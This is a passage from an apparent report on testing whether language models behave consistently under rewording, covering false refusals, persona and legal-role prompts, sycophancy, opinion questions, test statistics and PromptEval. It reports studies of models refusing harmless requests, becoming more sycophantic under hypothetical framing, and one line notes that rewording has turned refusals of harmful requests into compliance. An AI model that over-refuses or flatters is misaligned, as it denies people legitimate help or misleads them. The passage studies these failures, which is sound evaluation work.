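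The results for robot scoring are also mixed. Jeung and colleagues found that reasoning led to more contradictions between paraphrases for Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3 Flash, although their average error hardly changed. Reasoning also made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent, but it made GPT-5.1 more consistent.

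## Refusals and other behaviour under rewording

The bank's assistant must state the late fee and decline to give investment advice. The fee question has one correct answer, $25, however a customer asks it, but there is no single correct way to decline. The assistant could apologise and stop, suggest an appointment with an adviser, or explain what a share is without naming one to buy. A tester has to decide which of these replies count as declining before checking whether rewording changes anything.

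The assistant can also fail by giving advice that it should withhold, or by making a false refusal, such as declining to answer "How do I kill a standing order?" because one word sounds violent, though the request is harmless. Consistency doesn't rule out either error, since an assistant that declined every message would treat all paraphrases alike.

### Wording as evidence of intent

Whether a model should refuse a request can depend on how the person asks, whereas a maths problem has the same answer whoever asks it. "Someone got into my account. How could they have done it?" and "How could I get into someone's account?" ask for much of the same information, but the first probably comes from a victim. A good model would describe common scams in reply to the first and be more guarded with the second. Because the acceptable responses differ, the two questions aren't phrasings of the same test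 item.

Under Anthropic's guidelines, its model Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request and may be more cautious when someone clearly has harmful intentions. The guidelines also cover restrictions like the bank's. If an airline tells its assistant not to discuss the weather, Claude should assume there is a business reason and tell customers who ask that it can't discuss the subject. By the same reasoning, the bank's assistant should decline both "What would you do in my place?" and "Which stocks should I buy?", because the bank's restriction applies to the subject however a customer words the question.

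A user's intent is often unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, which could be for a holiday display or for building explosives. OpenAI used to train its models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on how harmful the prompt seemed. In the paper of the same name, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) call this approach brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead penalised unsafe replies and rewarded safe ones for being helpful, so the model can also give a partial answer. This might make wording matter less, since the reward depends on what the reply contains. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than the earlier o3, but the comparison groups prompts by intent and doesn't test several wordings of the same request.

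Some changes in a prompt's tone should change how the assistant replies but not whether it refuses. If a customer writes that she has lost most of her savings and begs for a stock tip, the assistant should still decline, but more gently than it would with a curious student. A tester can score the decision and the manner separately, and require only the decision to stay the same.

Rewording has also turned models' refusals of harmful requests into compliance. For harmless requests, the main concern is false refusal.

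### What an overall refusal rate leaves out

Like an accuracy score, a false-refusal rate doesn't show whether the errors come from particular requests or from their wording. At a rate of 5%, a customer who is wrongly refused might get help by rewording her request, or she might be refused however she words it.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a collection called ParaGuard to tell such cases apart. They took 2,000 harmless but risky-sounding prompts from three existing benchmarks and generated five variants of each. Some variants swapped words or changed the register, others made keywords sound milder or harsher, and the rest were freer rewrites. Automatic filters kept only variants that were similar in meaning to the original, differed enough from it in their letters and had a middling risk score. This left about 10,700 prompts,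 which they gave to nine models at temperature 0 with a fixed safety instruction. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "can't".

For each refused prompt, the team found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered, and gave each pair a score:

score = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift is the average distance between the embeddings of the two prompts' tokens. Probability shift is the average difference in how likely the model finds those tokens, and perplexity contrast compares how unlikely it finds each prompt as a whole. The average score over the five pairs is the refused prompt's confusion index. From this index, Anonto and colleagues compute three figures for each model:

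- The model's own confusion index is the average over its refused prompts.
- The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75.
- The confusion depth is the standard deviation of the index, which shows whether some refusals are much more inconsistent than others.

The last column here multiplies the confusion rate by the number of refusals:

| Model | False-refusal rate | Confusion rate | Refusals with an index of 0.75 or more |
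|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.13% | 3,344 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.92% | 3,039 |
| o3 | 8.15% | 29.70% | 260 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.29% | 41.30% | 278 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.81% | 20.70% | 107 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.40% | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 40.88% | 204 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 6.10% | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.90% | 2.45% | 5 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts, 499 and 500, so an ordinary benchmark would give them about the same score, but their confusion rates differ by a factor of 100. Models that refused more prompts did not always have higher confusion rates. Qwen 3 8B refused more than twice as many prompts as Qwen 2.5 7B but had a lower confusion rate.

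However, the index doesn't count contradictions directly. Refusing only one of two nearly identical prompts would be the clearest contradiction, yet all three parts of the score would be close to zero. The five neighbours also don't have to be paraphrases of the refused prompt, because the search covers everything the model answered. The Llama 2 models refused most prompts, so many of their neighbours must have come from other requests.

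The factor of 100 depends heavily on the threshold too. The average index is 0.749 for Llama 2 13B and 0.670 for Qwen 3 8B, with standard deviations of about 0.03. A threshold of 0.67 would put roughly half of Qwen's refusals in the confused group, along with nearly all of Llama's. Counting the clusters in which a model answered some versions and refused others would be simpler, but the paper doesn't report this.

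Some of the differing decisions may be reasonable, because the filter for meaning accepted cosine similarities as low as 0.60 and a harsher keyword can change what a request seems to be for. ParaGuard's figures therefore illustrate how much variation an overall rate could hide, but they are weak evidence about how consistent any particular model is.

Anonto and colleagues report that Mistral 7B's refusals were less consistent for low-risk paraphrases than for risky-sounding ones. The confusion rate was 59.4% for the low-risk paraphrases, from only about 32 refusals, and 27.8% for the risky-sounding ones, from about 18. Another group of low-risk paraphrases, which shared fewer characters with the originals, had a rate of 27.3%. The amount of shared text might explain the difference better than risk does.

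### Personas, tasks and prompt wording

Prompts often mention who is asking or whose view the model should take. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how 15 personas, such as "a Muslim person" or "a woman", affect false refusals in 16 open models. The three tasks were rating how polite a text is, rating how offensive a text is, and inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

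The team wrote nine versions of the prompt for each task, combining three phrasings with three reply formats. The model was either free to reply in any form, told to give only a label, or told that it must pick one. Testing every combination would have taken too many runs, so the team randomly drew ten pairs of persona and prompt for each text. This gave 30,000 prompts for inference, 50,000 for politeness and 47,010 for offensiveness. All models ran at temperature 0.

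The false-refusal rates for some of the models were:

| Model | Inference | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 12.56% | 35.69% | 87.36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06% | 1.59% | 23.45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0.10% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0.15% | 11.86% | 17.27% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05% | 7.71% | 13.18% |
| Average of all 16 | 1.37% | 5.64% | 14.68% |

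The inference average comes almost entirely from the two Llama 2 models. Without them, the average is about 0.03%. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues estimated each factor's contribution by measuring how far the refusal rate moves, on average, once the factor's value is known. The model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the prompt version. In the published averages, a model's refusal rate differs from the overall rate by about 9 points on average, a task's by about 5 and a persona's by about 2.

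The prompt version had a small effect on average, but individual models reacted in different ways. Qwen1.5 32B refused 52.0% of the offensiveness prompts that left the reply open, compared with 17.3% of all offensiveness prompts. Each format made up about a third of the prompts, so nearly all of its refusals came from the open format, as did nearly all of Gemma 2 9B's. Llama 2 13B refused less often in the open format (74.3%) than overall (87.4%). The reply format could therefore matter a great deal to a developer who uses only one of these models.

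Scoring may account for some of this. The team detected refusals by checking whether replies began with certain words, including "No,". A reply such as "No, that isn't offensive" would therefore count as a refusal, and a model is more likely to answer this way when the format is open.

Refusal rates also varied by persona. Averaged over models and tasks, the rate was 14.67% for a Black persona, 12.34% for a white one and 4.32% for "a man". The Asian persona was not among the five with the most refusals, so the models didn't react equally to every mention of race. But changing the persona can also change the request. In one inference prompt, the model has to say whether "a {persona}" would classify two sentences in a certain way. A model that declines to guess how a Black person would judge a text may be avoiding a generalisation about a group, so it is debatable whether this counts as a false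 refusal.

### When a stated role backfires

Telling a model that the user works in law can make it refuse more harmless requests. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 1,000 harmless prompts about subjects such as violence and illegal acts, with and without an opening statement that the user was a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court. In English, both statements significantly increased refusals by three of the models. The fourth, Qwen 3 8B, refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without a stated role and hardly more with one.

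The team then tested the supreme-court statement on French and German translations. Averaged over the five subjects, the refusal rates were:

| Model | French, no role | French, with role | German, no role | German, with role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 46.4% | 16.4% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4% | 12.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.6% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.6% |

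For Apertus, a Swiss model, the same statement had a large effect in French and a small one in German. The team checked the model's German replies by hand and confirmed that the detector hadn't missed any refusals.

The effect also appeared on real documents for some models. Kucherenko and colleagues asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. In English, the role statement raised Llama's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%. Gemma refused almost no requests with or without it.

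Adding a role gives the model new information, so it isn't a paraphrase. If that information changes anything, it should make these requests look more reasonable. Rewording the role statement didn't significantly change the results, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on one particular wording. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that such prompts are already close to what safety training teaches models to refuse, and that a claim of authority is enough to make the model refuse. They didn't test this explanation, but they point to a similar finding in cybersecurity, where telling a model that the user had authorization also increased refusals.

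### Honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

*Say It Another Way* (2025) reports that small changes in wording can also alter how models respond to a test for stereotypes. In 2026, a small team spent five days checking whether the same happens with tests of honesty, attempted persuasion and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They ran 14 models on 26 variations of each base prompt, from formatting changes and typos to shifts in sentiment and framing.

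To save money, the researchers used only two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy. This let them send each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times. Repeats matter because the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and an answer on another. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), this happened with 5% to 12% of prompts even at temperature 0, although inconsistent judging caused some of the changes.

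The results were noisy, and the same change often had different effects on different models and tests. More capable models weren't clearly steadier, and changes of framing didn't clearly matter more than changes of formatting. Many of the original scores were also close to 0 or 1, which left them little room to fall or rise, respectively.

Two base prompts with four repeats gave eight replies per variation, so only large effects would have been detectable. If a model behaved honestly half the time, its score on eight replies would have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points from chance alone.

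The clearest effect was on sycophancy. Nearly all the models' behaviour changed more when the team reworded the prompt than when it repeated the original. Phrasing the request as a hypothetical consistently made models more sycophantic. The effect was larger for less capable models, though a few weak Llama models account for much of that pattern. The team picked this result out of many combinations of test and variation, some of which would look significant by chance. A hypothetical can also change what someone is asking. A bank customer who writes "Suppose someone put all her savings into one company" may want a general discussion, while one who writes "I've put all my savings into one company" may need a warning. These results are some reason to try several wordings in such tests, but they don't establish how large the effect usually is.

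### Opinion questions

A tester can check whether a model gives the same answer to a reworded opinion question, even though the question has no correct answer. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) wrote 200 questions about technology, public policy, work and education with help from GPT-4o mini, and added five paraphrases of each. They required five models to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature 0.

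For each question, the consistency rate is the share of answers that match the model's most common one. The average was about 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, slightly less for Gemini 2.0 Flash and about 90% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored somewhat lower.

A high consistency rate may say little about whether a model holds a stable view of each question. A program that ignored the questions and said "Yes" at random 90% of the time would also score about 90% with five paraphrases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

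κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a model gives the same answer to the original question and a paraphrase 90% of the time. If it says "Yes" to half of all questions and "No" to the rest, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If it says "Yes" to 90% of questions, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.44.

Correcting for chance agreement separated the models much more clearly. Kappa was 0.665 for Claude, 0.642 for Gemini and 0.638 for DeepSeek, but 0.312 for Llama and 0.307 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo also matched each other's answers on 92.9% of prompts. This may be because both answered "Yes" to nearly everything, but the paper doesn't report how often each model gave each answer.

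Claude had the highest kappa, meaning it was the most consistent across paraphrases, but it agreed with the other models on only 33% to 48% of prompts. A model can therefore be consistent without giving the usual answer. Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that alignment and reasoning design affect consistency more than size does, but their study can't establish this because it compares five models that differ in many ways, and the sizes of most of them are undisclosed.

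Some of the changed answers may also be sensible. One question asks whether higher education should be free for students. Its paraphrases include whether governments should eliminate tuition fees and whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". A person could think free education is fair without wanting the government to pay for it, and rent is a financial burden even where tuition is free. One author checked all the paraphrases and corrected about 7% of them, but nobody else reviewed the decisions. Paraphrases of opinion questions need even closer checking than those of factual questions, because small differences like these can change an answer from yes to no.

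## What a passed test supports about other phrasings

The bank's testers type "What is the late fee?", get $25 and record a pass. If they then expect the assistant to answer "How much does the bank charge for paying late?" correctly as well, they are relying on an argument like this:

1. The model passed the test with phrasing x.
2. Phrasing x′ is equivalent to x.
3. If the model passes under one phrasing, it passes under every equivalent phrasing.
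4. So the model will pass with phrasing x′.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but any of the premises can be false.

The pass itself may come from a scoring error or, at a temperature above 0, from a lucky run.

The phrasings may also differ in meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write about 5,000 new versions of benchmark instructions, which an annotator then checked. About 90% of the versions were valid for LMentry, a set of simple language tasks, compared with 84% for the harder tasks of BIG-bench Hard. For LMentry, the rate was 96% when GPT-3.5 Turbo described the task before writing instructions for it, and 79% when the team split this process into three requests. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that testers don't need to check such paraphrases by hand. They may be right for an average over 200 templates, because a few bad ones hardly change it. But if a model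 fails one paraphrase out of 50, someone has to read that paraphrase to know whether the model was at fault.

The remaining premise is the uniformity assumption that if a system handles one input in a class correctly, it handles all of them correctly. Software testers have relied on this assumption for decades and have also studied when it is justified.

### The uniformity assumption in software testing

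Most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could test. Testers would therefore like a small set of tests that a program can pass only if it also works on every other input. *Part III Test Data Generation*, from a textbook on software testing, calls this the "logical requirement" on a test set.

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that passing one test set can in principle show that a program has no errors. Their theorem concerns the criterion a tester uses to choose test sets. A criterion is reliable if a program that passes one test set chosen by it would pass them all. It is valid if, whenever a program has an error, at least one such test set reveals it. If a program passes one test set and the criterion is both reliable and valid, the program would pass every other test set that meets the criterion. An error would make it fail at least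 one of these sets, so it has none.

Goodenough and Gerhart pointed out that the theorem is useful only if a tester can show that a criterion is reliable. They gave examples in which even running every path through a program was not enough. Other researchers soon showed that no algorithm can provide a reliable and valid criterion for every program.

Testers often use equivalence partitioning. They divide the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and test one or a few members of each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. One of their examples is a program that reads three side lengths and names the type of triangle. If a tester enters 3, 3, 3 and gets "equilateral", this doesn't show that the program gives the right answer for 5, 5, 5, or that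 it never labels an isosceles triangle equilateral.

Grouping inputs by both the correct answer and the program's actual answer would guarantee homogeneous classes, but a tester who could do this would already know where the program fails. If a failure later turns up in a class, the tester can always say that a finer division would have isolated it. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to shooting an arrow and then painting the target where it landed.

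Gaudel, in *Testing can be formal, too*, states the assumption as a formula. Let D be a class of inputs, and let Φ(t) mean that the program behaves correctly on input t. The uniformity hypothesis for D is

for every t₀ in D: if Φ(t₀) holds, then Φ(t) holds for every t in D

Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, describe the role of such hypotheses as

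hypotheses + success on the test set ⇒ correctness

If an incorrect program passes the test set, it must violate one of the hypotheses. Weaker hypotheses require more tests. A tester who assumes the program is correct needs no tests, while one who assumes almost nothing has to try every input.

Bernot and colleagues illustrate their method with a program that inserts a number into a sorted list. A number no greater than the first entry goes at the front, and any other number goes further along. A tester might assume that the program handles all numbers that go further along in the same way, and test only the insertion of 5 into the list 2, 4, 9. A more cautious tester could divide these inputs by whether the number goes second, third or later, and each division would weaken the assumption but add a test.

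According to Gaudel, a tester should never present a test set without its hypotheses. *Formal Methods for Software Testing* notes that the hypotheses also show where further tests or proofs would be useful. By this standard, a benchmark that uses one phrasing per item should come with a statement that its score represents other phrasings only if the model treats them the same way as the tested one.

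### Why inspecting the code doesn't help

For an ordinary program, a tester can often support the uniformity assumption by reading the code. Suppose the bank's billing software charges $25 if a payment is at least one day late and nothing otherwise. The tester can see that payments 3 and 4 days late run the same line of code, so a correct result for one supports the other. If another line raised the fee to $40 after 30 days, the tester would see that too and test both sides of the 30-day limit.

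A language model's code applies nearly the same sequence of calculations to every prompt, with no line specific to questions about the late fee. The answer depends on billions of learned numbers, so one prompt can exercise almost all of the code without showing how the model handles any other prompt.

Gaudel's theory also requires a program to behave like a mathematical function, unaffected by its internal state. A model that samples its replies doesn't meet this condition, since the same prompt can produce different answers. For such a model, uniformity could at most mean that the probability of a correct answer is the same under every phrasing. Even then, a pass with x would not guarantee a pass with x′.

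Language models sometimes pass an item with one phrasing and fail it with another, even when people mark the replies, so the uniformity assumption is false as a general rule. It may still hold for particular items, possibly including the late fee one, but a pass with one phrasing isn't enough to show that it does.

Gaudel describes another common assumption, the regularity hypothesis, that a program that works on all inputs up to a certain size also works on larger ones. Testers who try only short questions similarly assume that the model will handle customers' long messages. Zhang and colleagues found evidence against that assumption in their padding experiments, where adding irrelevant text changed some answers.

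### What a single pass is worth

A pass is still evidence about other phrasings. Suppose the bank knows from earlier tests that its assistant answers 80% of items correctly under every phrasing, fails 10% under every phrasing, and answers the other 10% correctly under half of the phrasings. For a random item and a random phrasing, the chance of a pass is

0.80 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.85

The chance of passing under two random phrasings of the same item is

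0.80 × 1² + 0.10 × 0² + 0.10 × 0.5² = 0.825

If the assistant has passed under one phrasing, its chance of passing under another is therefore 0.825/0.85, or about 97%, up from 85%. The chance rises mainly because the pass rules out the items that the assistant always fails. A failure would have lowered it to about 17%.

How much a pass under one phrasing raises the chance of a pass under another depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose an assistant's accuracy is 85%. If it passed each item under 85% of its phrasings, the chance of passing under another phrasing would stay at 85% after a pass. If it always passed 85% of items and always failed the rest, a pass under one phrasing would guarantee a pass under all others.

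A tester who knows the flip rate for two random phrasings doesn't need the whole distribution. In half of all flips, the pass comes first, so

P(next phrasing fails, given a pass) = flip rate / (2 × accuracy)

In the bank's example, only the 10% of mixed items can flip, and they flip half the time, so the flip rate is 5%. By the formula, the chance that an item passed under one phrasing fails under another is 0.05/(2 × 0.85), or about 3%. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the annotations of Hua and colleagues imply that two templates disagree on about 4% of questions. At 90% accuracy, Gemma 2 would get about 2% of the questions it answers correctly under one template wrong under another.

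That 2% applies only to those questions and templates. To use the formula, the bank would need a flip rate measured on its own items, with the kinds of wording its customers use.

### A bound that needs no earlier results

Without such a flip rate, the bank can test a random sample of phrasings. The testers first have to say which distribution they are sampling from, such as all messages in which customers asked about the late fee last year. They draw n messages, send each one to the assistant once, and check the replies. Let θ be the share of all these messages that would get a wrong answer. Hamlet and Taylor give the probability that n independent tests reveal at least one failure as

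1 − (1 − θ)^n

so all n tests pass with probability (1 − θ)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of θ for which this probability is 5%:

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Phrasings tested, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

For larger samples with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where n is the number of messages tested. If the assistant failed more than 5% of the messages, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing 59 in a row. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 5%, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to expect beforehand.

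A bound of 95% after one pass is consistent with the 97% chance of passing again in the earlier example, because that calculation used knowledge of how the assistant does on other items. The bound is calculated without that knowledge, so it has to allow for the possibility that "What is the late fee?" is one of very few phrasings that work.

If one message fails, the testers can't discard it and keep the same bound. With one failure in the sample, they need 93 messages to show that the failure rate is below 5%. If the bank rewrites its prompt to fix the failure, it needs a new sample, because it has adjusted the prompt to pass the old one. Hamlet and Taylor likewise warn that tests built up during debugging provide little evidence of a program's reliability after the faults they exposed have been fixed.

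Hamlet and Taylor calculate that it takes about 4.6 million successful tests to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses. When they wrote in 1990, testing on that scale was impractical for most programs because no software could check the results. The bank can check automatically whether a reply gives the fee as $25, but deciding whether a reply declines to give investment advice needs a judge, and a judge's mistakes weaken the bound. If the judge misses half of the bad replies, 59 recorded passes limit the true failure rate to about 10%, rather than 5%.

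### Searching for failures

The bank could also sort messages into kinds, such as short questions, misspelled questions and long stories, and test one of each. Suppose there are 25 equally common kinds, and the assistant always fails on one of them. A test with one message of each kind is certain to find the problem, while a test with 25 random messages has about a 64% chance of finding it (1 − (24/25)^25).

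This example favours partitioning because it assumes that the bank has found exactly the right kinds. Hamlet and Taylor looked at more realistic cases, in which most classes contained both successes and failures, and found that partitioning had only a small advantage. In one case, 32 random tests were as likely to reveal a failure as one test in each of 25 classes. Partitioning helped most when some classes had a much higher failure rate than the rest and their share of the tests was larger than their share of ordinary use.

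So it makes sense for the bank to test many misspelled messages if typing errors seem likely to cause trouble. But a search for failures doesn't measure how often customers get wrong answers. To measure that, Hamlet and Taylor say, the tests have to follow the "operational distribution", in which each input appears as often as it does in normal use. They calculate that passing one test in each of 100 classes supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, however well the classes are chosen.

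### Many items and few phrasings

The 59 messages about the late fee support a claim about that item alone. If the testers had instead drawn 59 messages from all questions about fees, the bound would apply to fee questions as a whole. However, an item that makes up 1% of those questions would be missing from 55% of such samples (0.99^59), and in those samples the result would be the same even if the assistant failed that item every time.

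A claim about each item separately takes many more tests. To be 95% confident that all 20 items in a bank have failure rates below 5%, each item requires about 99.74% confidence (0.95^(1/20)). That takes 117 passes per item, or 2,340 in total. Hamlet and Taylor make a similar point about partitions, where every class has to meet a stricter standard than the program as a whole.

Benchmarks usually have many items, and a study of phrasing tests each one several times. Results for the same item tend to agree, so they contain less information than the same number of independent results. With N items, K phrasings of each, accuracy p and a correlation ρ between verdicts on the same item, the variance of the average score is

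p(1 − p)/(NK) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is called the design effect. For 100 items in 10 phrasings each, with a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 results are equivalent to about 182 independent tests (1,000/5.5). At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points, compared with 1.9 points for 1,000 independent tests.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic because the correlation roughly equals the share of the variance in verdicts that lies between items, and that share was about half for most of the open models in Brittlebench.

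Adding phrasings soon stops helping:

| Phrasings of each of 100 items | Total tests | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 133 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 198 |

Testing these 100 items can't give more information about average accuracy than 200 independent tests would, however many phrasings are used. Adding items is therefore the better way to estimate that average, but measuring how often answers flip requires several phrasings of each item.

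If all 1,000 tests passed, the formula for independent tests would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. Using 182 tests in the formula would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The 1.6% figure is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes the uncertainty of an average, and when no test fails, the results can't be used to estimate the correlation. A more cautious tester could count only one phrasing of each item, which gives a bound of 3%.

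The same problem can arise with a single item. Suppose the testers write six questions about the late fee and have a language model make ten slightly different versions of each. If the results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 phrasings provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, and 60 passes put an upper bound of only about 24% on the failure rate.

### PromptEval: estimating accuracy under many templates

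A tester who wants to know how accuracy varies over 100 templates could run every item under every template. For an MMLU subject with 250 items, that takes 25,000 replies from each model. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, propose a method called PromptEval that needs only a small part of this table. It works like this:

1. Choose a small number of template and item pairs, so that each template and each item appears about equally often.
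2. Run the model on these pairs and record the verdicts.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts the missing verdicts.
4. Estimate each template's accuracy from its recorded and predicted verdicts.
5. Sort the templates by estimated accuracy and read off the quantiles.

The statistical model comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, known as the Rasch model, each template i has a number θ_i for how well the language model does with it, and each item j has a difficulty β_j. The probability of a correct answer is

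P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

For a template with θ = 1, the probability of a pass is 88% on an easy item with β = −1 and 50% on a harder one with β = 1. For a template with θ = 0, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. An item's verdicts under some templates therefore help to predict its verdicts under others. Suppose the tester has run two of a template's four items and recorded one pass and one failure. If the predicted probabilities of a pass on the other two are 0.88 and 0.50, the template's estimated accuracy is (1 + 0 + 0.88 + 0.50)/4, or about 60%.

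PromptEval can also use features of the templates, such as embeddings of their text or whether they contain a colon. Templates with similar features then get similar estimates, which generally made the results more accurate.

If the accuracies for 100 templates are sorted from lowest to highest, the 5% quantile is the fifth value and the median is the fiftieth. Polo and colleagues interpret the 95% quantile as the accuracy an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user without such experience might get.

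The PromptEval paper tested the method on completed tables for three benchmarks, giving it a small part of each table and comparing its estimates with the true quantiles. PromptEval estimated the median well from only 200 verdicts, less than 1% of the average table for an MMLU subject. The lowest and highest quantiles usually needed more verdicts. Overall, the paper reports accurate estimates from about as many verdicts as running two to four templates in full would produce.

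The simpler alternative is to average the recorded verdicts for each template, but this works badly with so few tests. With 200 verdicts for 100 templates, each template has two, so its estimate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This makes the templates look far more different than they are.

The formula assumes that a better template raises the chance of success on every item, but Sadrieh found that many templates help with some items and hurt with others. PromptEval's estimates of a template's overall accuracy can still be good, as the comparison with complete tables shows, but the method isn't designed to find the items on which a particular template fails.

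Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on all of MMLU with 100 layouts. Scores averaged over the 57 subjects changed relatively little across layouts, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best model under every one. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst layouts was about 10 points for most models.

This gap could be due to chance. An average subject has about 250 questions. If any two layouts gave different results on 10% of them, and neither was generally better, chance would produce a gap of about 7 points between the best and worst of 100 layouts. The layout that scored best on a subject may therefore be no better than average on new questions from that subject.

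### An average, a quantile and every phrasing

A model can have a good average accuracy and still do badly under some templates. Suppose one model scores 85% under all 100 templates, and another scores 90% under 90 of them and 40% under the other ten. Both average 85%. The second model has the higher median, at 90%, but its 5% quantile is only 40%. Mizrahi and colleagues found a similar difference on LMentry. Models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 under their best instructions but did worse on average, because they performed poorly under many of the others.

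For the bank, claims of this kind need different tests:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| At least 95% of customers' questions about the late fee get the right answer. | 59 passes on messages drawn at random from those customers |
| Under at least 95 of 100 given templates, the assistant answers 80% of all items correctly. | The complete table of results, or an estimate from PromptEval |
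| The assistant gives the right fee under every possible phrasing. | A proof, since no sample is enough |

The template quantile is useful to the bank's developers, who choose one template and use it for all items. It doesn't describe an unlucky customer's experience, because customers write their own questions, and someone whose wording causes trouble in a question about the late fee may have no trouble with one about the overdraft fee.

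Even 10,000 passes on randomly drawn messages would leave an upper bound of 0.03% on the error rate, or 300 wrong answers per million questions. A claim about every phrasing can be tested only if there are few phrasings. If customers had to press a button marked "Late fee", the bank would know the exact text the assistant receives and could test it repeatedly.

### Whether generated paraphrases resemble users' wording

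The bounds and quantiles above apply only to the population of phrasings the tester sampled from. Most studies use software-generated phrasings, which may differ from what users write.

Mizrahi and colleagues' annotator checked whether each paraphrase was coherent and relevant to the task. A paraphrase can pass that check even if no user would write it. It may also be easier for a model than what users write, which Romanou and colleagues suspected was true of GPT-4o's paraphrases.

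Generated sets also misrepresent how often people use each phrasing. In one experiment, Polo and colleagues had ChatGPT write 10,000 versions of the instructions for a model judge, then deleted versions that were too similar to others until 100 remained. The ranking of the four models changed with 36% of these versions. This is good evidence that the judge's wording matters, but removing similar versions makes a set more varied without making it more typical. Suppose half of the bank's customers just type "late fee?" and the assistant misunderstands it. Half of the customers then get a wrong answer, but in a set of 100 different phrasings, this one adds only one percentage point to the failure rate.

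Polo and colleagues acknowledge that PromptEval does not settle which templates to include, which they call the key challenge for tests with many prompts. The bank's best source of phrasings is probably its customers' past messages. People should pick out the late-fee questions by reading a random sample of all messages, because using only those the assistant had recognised as fee questions would leave out the ones it had misunderstood. Before the assistant is in use, the bank can use messages to human staff, although customers may write differently to a machine.

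If real messages are scarce, the bank can still use generated ones and adjust the result for the most obvious differences. Suppose 30% of customers' messages contain typing errors, and the assistant fails on 1% of correctly spelled phrasings and 8% of misspelled ones. The estimated failure rate for customers is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 8%, or 3.1%. Without typing errors in the test, the estimate would have been 1%. The bank can adjust only for differences it knows about, so it should also compare the result with the failure rate on whatever real messages it has.

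## Metamorphic testing

The bank can grade replies about the late fee automatically because it knows that the fee is $25. For most of the other messages in last year's records, nobody has written down the correct reply. If a customer asked how much interest she would pay if she cleared her balance in four uneven instalments, for example, a clerk would need several minutes to work it out. The bank might have 100,000 messages to test with but only enough budget to grade a few hundred.

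### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. The oracle problem is that many programs have no practical oracle. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed testing such a program by checking a relation between its outputs.

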